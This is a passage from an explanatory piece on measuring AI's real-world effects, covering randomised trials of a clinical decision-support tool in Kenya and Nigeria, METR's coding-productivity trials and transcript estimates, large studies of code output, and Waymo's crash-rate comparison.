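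From March, when the main study period began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. In absolute terms, they made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and just under 50% of visits with it.

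The raters often disagreed. Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and Korom and colleagues scored their agreement on whether there was an error at between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually makes a real effect harder to see, so it probably didn't create the improvement.

A bigger concern is that AI Consult changed the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with AI and 490 without. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where clinicians can raise their scores just by writing down more of what the patient told them. Some of the improvement may still be real, because clinicians with AI also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, versus 13.0).

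Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the notes. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly more than the physicians' agreed with each other, but they mostly showed larger benefits. Treatment errors were 22% lower in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% lower in o3's. Korom and colleagues suggest this could be Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and other OpenAI models then graded those notes.

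The benefit also depended on how hard Penda pushed its staff to use the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. By the end, clinicians with AI left a red alert unresolved in about 20% of visits, against about 40% in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them. OpenAI, which funded the study, described Penda's efforts as crucial for uptake.

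Penda also phoned patients about a week after their visits. The share who weren't feeling better was 3.8% with AI and 4.3% without. That difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' reports can also mislead. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. For example, someone who wants antibiotics for a cold may be satisfied if they get them.

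### The randomised trial

The trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* began four days after the rollout ended, and its main measure was patients' recovery. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, so each officer's patients were all in the same group.

Research assistants screened 17,626 people, obtained consent from the eligible ones, and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visit. They called every day until the patient answered, and lost touch with only 90 of 9,702 patients. Six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed the problems patients reported, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

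The analysis included 9,347 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), the inconclusive result mentioned in the first section.

Some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult during the rollout weeks earlier. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who used it learned to avoid common mistakes. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. If officers kept those habits, the control group would have done better than officers who had never used the tool, and the trial would understate its effect. Colonoscopy has the opposite problem, because doctors who lose skill may make the software look more useful than it is.

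### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The odds of treatment failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. The odds were 102/4,591, or 0.0222, with AI and 94/4,560, or 0.0206, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.08, so the AI group did slightly worse before any adjustment. Because treatment failure was so rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two failure rates.

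The reversal probably happened because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, a simple comparison of the two groups partly reflects differences between the clinics.

Suppose one clinic has a failure rate of 4% without AI and 3% with it, and another has rates of 1% and 0.8%. AI lowers the rate at both. But if 3,000 of the 4,000 AI patients attend the first clinic and 3,000 of the 4,000 control patients attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.45% with AI and 1.75% without it, an example of Simpson's paradox.

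In the Kenyan trial, the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. News coverage of the trial can be confusing because it gives different figures for the same non-significant result. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, based on the adjusted ratio, which is the better guide. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

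### Better notes, ignored alerts and cheaper antibiotics

The six physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for completeness and 1.71 times for the treatment plan, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. Because good ratings are common, the percentage of good ratings rose by less than the odds ratios suggest. If half of the diagnoses had been appropriate without AI, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 64% were appropriate with it, not 87%.

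The software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may contain the model's text. When the researchers looked at particular decisions, they found no clear improvement. Among the fever patients whose records they checked, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with AI and 46% without it. Correct treatment could mean giving no antibiotics. Officers diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure about as often with AI as without it. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients and could have missed a moderate benefit.

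Officers often received good advice but didn't fully follow it. The physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was unjustified 71.6% of the time. Because they reviewed only red alerts, their ratings don't cover cases where the model gave a green tick to a serious mistake.

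The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it measured effectiveness under ordinary conditions. A clinic that coached its staff as heavily as Penda did during the rollout might benefit more from the tool.

Antibiotics cost less with AI, averaging $3.71 per patient compared with $3.85 without it. The adjusted saving was 15 cents (confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building the software and training staff. Officers prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients at similar rates in both groups, so they may have chosen cheaper ones with AI. But the researchers decided only after the trial to analyse costs, and they compared several kinds of medicine without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

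### Protocol deviations and rare harms

The researchers recorded 921 departures from the trial's plan, mostly because of how clinics normally work. In 570 consultations, the officer hadn't agreed to take part. Another 306 involved more than one officer, for reasons such as shift changes and follow-up visits. A software error also gave some control officers access to AI Consult. It affected 45 consultations before staff fixed it, too few to change the main result much.

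The trial was far too small to establish that AI Consult is safe. Deaths or hospital admissions numbered 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 and a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a large reduction in serious events to a near doubling. Unlike MASAI, the Swedish mammogram trial, the Kenyan trial had no preset limit on how much worse the new method could be.

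Reviewers attributed none of the serious events to AI Consult. When no such event occurs among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 4,693 patients, that upper limit is about 6 in 10,000, or some 250 people a year at a network with Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The actual number could be zero. The limit assumes that the reviewers would recognise harm from the model's advice.

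### How many patients a larger trial would need

The researchers had planned for AI Consult to halve treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Their adjusted estimate was much smaller, at about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The rule of thumb from the first section, n = 16p(1 − p)/d², gives the number needed in each group. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the average rate p is 0.0175 and the difference d is 0.005:

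n = 16 × 0.0175 × 0.9825 / 0.005² ≈ 11,000

Deaths and hospital admissions matter more, but they are rarer. They affected 31 of the 9,347 patients, or about 0.33%. A 25% reduction would bring that down to about 0.25%, so p is 0.0029 and d is 0.000825:

n = 16 × 0.0029 × 0.9971 / 0.000825² ≈ 68,000

These numbers are for a trial that randomises patients individually. The researchers had planned for 1.5 times as many to allow for randomising officers instead. The table applies the same factor to all three cases.

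| Outcome and reduction | Patients per group | Both groups | With clustering (× 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,400 | 4,700 | 7,100 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 11,000 | 22,000 | 33,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, 0.33% to 0.25% | 68,000 | 136,000 | 204,000 |

On these assumptions, the actual trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a reduction of 5 failures per 1,000.

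The researchers estimated that a trial of rare serious events would need more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR it would need about 139,000. That is close to the 136,000 in the table, though the two calculations may use different assumptions. The figure of 204,000 could be too high, because clustering often matters less for very rare outcomes.

Running the trial for longer with the same officers wouldn't be enough. The clustering factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, grows with m, the number of patients per officer. With about 90 patients per officer, a factor of 1.5 implies that ρ, the similarity of outcomes among patients of the same officer, is about 0.0056. If the same 103 officers treated all 204,000 patients, each would see nearly 2,000, and the factor would rise to about 12. To keep it at 1.5, the trial would need around 2,300 officers, over twenty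 times as many as took part. After discussing the cost and logistics, the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### The Nigerian study

A smaller study in Kano, Nigeria, avoided some of these problems by comparing two treatment plans for the same patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026) recruited 660 patients at two private clinics in the first half of 2025. Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who examined them and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's public registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2026).

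A physician then examined the patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and graded the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. Until late February, a software error meant that physicians always saw the original plan first. Abaluck and colleagues discarded those ratings, which left 491 patients for this part of the study.

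The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41% in response to the model's advice. After 95% of consultations, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. With the advice, this share was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a medicine the patient needed (down 2.5 points from 38%), but health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered unhelpful. The physicians could sometimes guess which plan had used AI and tended to prefer the plan they thought had, which, if anything, would have made the advice look better than it was.

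The laboratory results also showed little improvement in health workers' decisions. Of the 49 patients whose results indicated anaemia, health workers had ordered a test for four before the advice and five after it. For urinary infection, the number rose from two to three out of 15. The advice led health workers to order fewer malaria tests, which was probably sensible because few patients had malaria. But it didn't make them significantly better at matching treatments to the conditions tested.

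Abaluck and colleagues then chose 59 patients for whom the treating physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. They gave the records to academic physicians, who had more training but hadn't met the patients. Two academics reviewed each case. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the advice reduced this by 16 percentage points. For the same 59 patients, the treating physicians saw a reduction of only 4 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

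With 59 patients, the gap between 16 and 4 points could be partly due to chance. The academics and the treating physicians disagreed more clearly about harm. The academics more often judged the AI-assisted plan less harmful, by a margin of 25 percentage points, while the treating physicians slightly more often judged it more harmful.

### Grading care from the notes

The two groups may have disagreed partly because the academics had the same kind of information as the model. Suppose a health worker records a fever and a headache but misses the patient's stiff neck, a possible sign of meningitis. The model suggests a reasonable plan for fever and headache, and a reviewer who reads only the notes approves of it. A physician who has examined the patient can see that the plan is dangerous.

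Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving the model the physicians' observations instead of the health workers'. Its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physicians' decisions, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem. Health workers also didn't filter the advice well. Of all the model's suggested changes, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers accepted.

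The treating physicians may sometimes have been wrong when they disagreed with the academics. They had ordered a test for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the extra treatment more than the treating physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Nobody followed these patients long enough to find out, and the patients never received the health workers' plans.

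This matters for automating studies, because a language model can grade thousands of notes in the time a physician needs for a few. Korom and colleagues suggest using models to grade notes after checking on a sample that the models agree with physicians. But if those physicians also read only the notes, agreement shows that the model reads notes much as they do, and both could miss the same stiff neck. A stronger check would compare the model's grades with a second examination or laboratory results.

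Machine grading doesn't always show larger benefits than human grading. When Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to assess the plans in Nigeria, its grades showed only small, non-significant reductions in harm, much like the treating physicians' grades. But GPT-5 graded far more harshly overall, flagging possible short-term harm in 96% of the original plans, compared with 52% for the physicians.

Reading the notes works better for catching mistakes visible in the record, such as prescribing a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy to a patient whose notes say she is pregnant. It is much less reliable for judging a diagnosis that depends on what the health worker asked or noticed.

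Another possible explanation for the Kenyan results is that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement. Officers may therefore have made better decisions that had little effect on recovery within two weeks. Even a serious missed diagnosis might not have visible effects in that time. If Njeri had sent the baby home, his cold could have cleared up before the second phone call. To find out whether the officers' decisions improved, researchers would have had to get physicians to re-examine at least a sample of the patients, as Abaluck and colleagues did in Nigeria.

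## AI coding tools and the trial that could not be repeated

A deployment study should be easier to run in software development than in a clinic, because programming tasks take hours rather than weeks and computers already record much of the work. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a careful randomised trial of AI coding tools in early 2025 and got a surprising result. When it tried again with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the comparison was no longer reliable. Researchers have since tried to estimate the tools' effect from transcripts, surveys and company records, which are cheaper to use but measure somewhat different things.

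### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to write. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. After they forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it.

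On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers could choose whether to use it. When they did, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and asked them to report how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

Fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip avoided a problem with earlier field experiments, which had counted lines of code or pull requests (sets of changes that a developer submits for review). AI can increase both without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code than the task needs. Laboratory experiments had a different weakness. In one, developers finished 56% faster with AI, but the task was to build a very basic web server, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

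In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20% of their time. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

As in the Kenyan clinic trial, the raw figures needed adjusting. The average AI task took 34% longer than the average task without AI, but the coin had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression of roughly this form:

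log(time taken) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the percentage change in time is e^b − 1. The developers' forecasts were good enough for this purpose. They correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so the developers could tell long tasks from short ones even though they were wrong about AI's effect.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

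Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and complicated, and the AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them. Finally, the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. This evidence comes from interviews, screen recordings and comparisons within small subgroups, and Becker and colleagues call it speculative.

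One participant, Domenic Denicola, described his experience on his website, domenic.me. He maintains jsdom, a project of over a million lines that imitates most of a web browser. When he had an agent write large numbers of tests, it kept ignoring the conventions in neighbouring files, so he had to check everything and rewrite his instructions. He had expected the main batch of tests to take an hour, but it took more than four. He also found that getting the agent to do repetitive work was a game-like task, more engaging than typing the code himself but probably no faster. That may partly explain why developers thought AI had saved them time.

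Many people objected that the developers were inexperienced with the tools, and only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Denicola, who was new to coding agents, doubts that inexperience mattered much because he found them easy to learn.

The developers also knew when they were using AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* points out that this was unavoidable, because nobody can make a placebo coding assistant. Knowing probably didn't cause the slowdown, though. The developers expected AI to help, so any extra effort should have made AI look better.

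Becker and colleagues stress that the result applies to a narrow group. They think AI could have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code even in early 2025. The developers also worked on one task at a time, with tools that are now badly out of date. Denicola thought running several agents at once offered the best hope of a large gain, but the trial wasn't designed to measure that.

### How the second trial lost its control group

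METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. In February, METR (2026) published two estimates but warned that neither was a reliable measure of how much AI now helps. Negative estimates mean tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
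|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so chance could explain the apparent savings. But a larger trial of the same kind wouldn't have solved the main problem, which was that the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing.

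By late 2025, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task with little supervision. More developers than before refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Among the participants METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

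A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has six tasks and submits only the first four.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a familiar bug | 1.0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Rework a delicate function | 2.0 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Update a settings page | 2.0 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Correct an error message | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Write 200 similar tests | 6.0 | 1.5 | No |
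| Move the project to a new library | 8.0 | 2.0 | No |

The six tasks take 20 hours without AI and 9.5 with it, so AI saves just over half the developer's time. The four submitted tasks take 6 hours either way, so a trial would find no saving. Randomisation makes the comparison between the submitted tasks fair, but the trial can't measure the time saved on the tasks the developer left out. A trial with a thousand such developers would give a more precise estimate, but the estimate would still be zero.

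Developers could also distort the result after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the developer in the example had submitted the library task, been refused AI and given up, those eight hours would be missing from the average for work without AI. That average would then be too low, and AI would look less useful than it is.

The lower pay probably made all this worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so developers had less reason to put up with tedious work. METR can't tell how much of the change was due to pay and how much to better tools, though its interviews suggest that the tools mattered more.

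Running agents in parallel caused a separate problem: developers no longer knew how to report their time. If a developer gives an agent a task, does unrelated work for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the task takes an hour by the clock but only 10 minutes of the developer's attention. Counting the full hour would hide most of the benefit.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true benefit for these developers. This assumes that the developers could tell which tasks AI would speed up most, and the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about AI. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found some support for the assumption. It estimated a time saving of 6% across all the tasks in METR's data, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would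 save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger gap, and didn't calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

TFD also tried to guess what the trial would have found with the missing tasks and developers included. If half were missing and would have benefited about as much as the most successful ones in the data, the time saving would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but they could still understate the saving if developers held back tasks like the one that would take 20 hours by hand.

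The cancer-screening trials didn't have this problem. In the Swedish mammogram trial, hardly any women opted out, and those screened without AI got ordinary screening, whereas a developer working without AI in late 2025 had to give up a tool they used every day. The more useful people find an AI system, the harder it is to recruit a control group, so trials of this kind are most likely to fail when the benefit is large.

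METR has suggested several new designs, each with drawbacks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but it would bring back the artificial conditions of earlier laboratory experiments. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent them from choosing between tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power. A short, intensive trial with higher pay might persuade them to cooperate, but it would cost more per hour, and METR would learn less about ordinary work.

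### Estimating the saving from transcripts

METR has also tried a method that needs no control group. Coding agents save transcripts of their sessions, so the data already exist and nobody has to give up AI. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI.

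OpenAI's GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts by summarising the agent's actions, but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then worked out which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results. It was told to ignore failed or abandoned work, as well as work needed only because of the agent, such as setting it up or fixing its trivial mistakes.

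METR estimated how long people worked by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was using several agents. For example, someone who typed messages in 12 windows would be counted as working for two hours. If GPT-5 estimated that the results would have taken ten hours without AI, the time savings factor would be 10/2, or 5.

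The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, but only one person worked this way, so it's hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the person.

METR checked the model's estimates of how long work would take without AI against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated it for eight pieces of work based on the resulting code and task descriptions. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias. If the model doubled every human estimate, the correlation would be perfect,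 but every time savings factor would be twice as high as it should be. The model's estimate was longer than the human one in most of the 34 cases.

The human estimates are also guesses. In the first trial, developers misjudged how AI had affected their time even on work they had just done. As with the machine grading of clinical notes, the check shows only that GPT-5's estimates are similar to those of METR's staff, and both could be wrong about how long the work would have taken.

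METR calls the results a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became, partly because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Of the eight tasks the fifth staff member assessed, 3.5 were of this kind, and they made up about 47% of that person's estimated time without AI. If an agent spends ten minutes building a dashboard that would have taken a day by hand, the speedup is huge, but the dashboard may be worth very little.

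The model also compares METR's specialists with a generic experienced engineer, who would be slower at their particular work. It sometimes counts a session as successful when the person gave up and closed it, and it can count the same work twice if they start again in a new session. The ten-minute windows create another bias, because time spent reading the agent's code without typing doesn't count as work.

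Even a correct factor would apply only to the hours people spend with the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't speed up. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, 16 from coding and four from meetings, which is an overall factor of 2.5. The bound is "soft" because someone who gained even more from AI outside their coding sessions could exceed it, though METR thinks this is unlikely for the seven people it studied.

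Of the six steps of a deployment study, this method automates the measurement and removes the assignment. It takes far less work than the first trial, where the developers worked for about 490 hours and METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand. But no one does the tasks without AI, so the comparison depends entirely on a model's estimates. METR suggests testing the method alongside a randomised trial, which would show how far off the estimates are. That trial would also need developers willing to work without AI.

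Surveys take even less effort. The publisher O'Reilly mentions one that METR ran in May 2026 with 349 respondents. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, engineers and researchers METR surveyed reported on average that AI had roughly doubled their output. That is within the range of the transcript estimates, but both methods share a weakness because they rely on a person's or a language model's estimate of how the work would have gone without AI. After the first trial, the developers' own estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

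### More code, but not much more software

Two large studies from 2026 use records of what developers produced, so they don't depend on anyone's estimate of time. Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard studied more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies, using data from Jellyfish, a firm that tracks the work of software teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they compared companies before and after adopting coding agents, making use of differences in when companies adopted them. For example, if output rose by 10% at a company that had just adopted agents and by 4% at companies that hadn't yet, the estimated effect would be six percentage points.

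After companies adopted agents, the number of lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But UA.News' *Study* reports no statistically significant change in how quickly companies completed the tasks and larger features they tracked, or in the size or complexity of that work. The share of pull requests for which reviewers requested corrections almost doubled. The average wait before a change became part of the product grew from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

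This is probably because AI made code faster to write but not much faster to check. Companies responded by increasing the share of employees who review code by 14%. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI for some reviewing, but people still wrote about three-quarters of the review comments.

By March 2026, 95% of the companies in this study had adopted agents, so few were left to show what would have happened without them. The adoption dates are also inexact. Chen and Stratton's earlier analysis of interactive tools, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, counted a company as having adopted AI when it began using a business licence. If employees had already been using personal accounts, the "before" period included some AI use, and the comparison would understate AI's effect.

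It may also be too early to judge. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) notes that many of the companies were still working out how and when to use agents. Jellyfish, discussing an earlier version of the research, suggests that some of the time saved may go into better testing and documentation, which could benefit customers even if they see no new features.

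The other study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own. It combines public records from GitHub, a site where developers share and manage code, with Microsoft's data on who used which tools.

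Demirer and colleagues also had trouble finding a control group, because many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. So they matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Anything else that changed during the year could therefore affect the comparison. People may also adopt a tool just as they start an ambitious project, when they would have written more code anyway. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. They also found no sign that the two groups were following different trends before adoption.

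The measured effect shrank at each step from code to finished software. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases (packaged versions that people can install) by only 20%. With all three generations of tools, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and 30% more releases.

Autocomplete increased releases by 10% and the second generation increased them by a further 20%, which together account for the whole rise in releases (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). Commits rose by about 140% with those two generations alone, still far more than releases.

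A 140% rise in commits may reflect longer hours or developers saving their changes more often, so it doesn't show that they finished their tasks 2.4 times as fast. Lines of code are an even worse measure of speed. In METR's first trial, Kwa notes, developers added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, yet took longer to finish them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort. How well one can replace the other is called the elasticity of substitution, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is very low. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output Y depends on the amount of code C and the amount of human reviewing H:

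Y = (0.5C⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Starting from C = H = 1, doubling the code increases output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code increases it by only 26%, because the amount of reviewing hasn't changed. If AI could also do the reviewing, H would grow and the limit would rise.

Releases are still an imperfect measure, because a team can put more into each one without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The study also doesn't cover the software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be.

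### Faster developers and faster AI progress

Coding tools matter especially at AI companies, where they could speed up AI development itself. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa has tried to work out what this means for Anthropic's research, though he says others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

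In Kwa's simplest model, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with that half. Producing eight times as much code would then make them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive overall. The true figure is lower if the new code is wordier or less useful than the old, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

Kwa finds it implausible that coding and other work substitute for each other as poorly as the GitHub study suggests. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would have to write code 114 times as fast as before while spending only 3.5% of their time on it. The two results don't directly conflict, because Kwa describes how researchers divide their own time, while Demirer and colleagues describe how code passes through several stages of review.

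In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. That rate depends on computing power as well as on how fast people work. Kwa cites a rough formula in which the pace of AI progress is proportional to researchers' output to the power of 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stayed the same, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. With three times as much computing power, they would need to be only about 1.4 times as productive.

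## Driverless cars: counting crashes over hundreds of millions of miles

By June 2026, Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. US regulators require it to report its crashes. There is no control group, because nobody randomly assigns trips to a computer or a human driver, so researchers estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance on similar roads. The estimate is good enough to show that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes. There is much less evidence about deaths, and the crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision.

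### How Waymo calculates its crash rate

Waymo publishes its calculation on its Safety Impact Data Hub website. The mileage figures come from the company's own records: 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required since 2021. Waymo counts a crash if anything hits one of its cars in traffic, whoever was at fault. It then looks for the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

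The human crash rates come from police crash records and official estimates of the distance people drive. The main result, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), was that Waymo's robotaxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
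| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Over 271.3 million miles, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers.

The crash rate for human drivers has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes, to be comparable with Waymo's. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo adds only one crashed vehicle to Waymo's records. In the US as a whole, there were about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the number of crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

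### How the adjustments change the result

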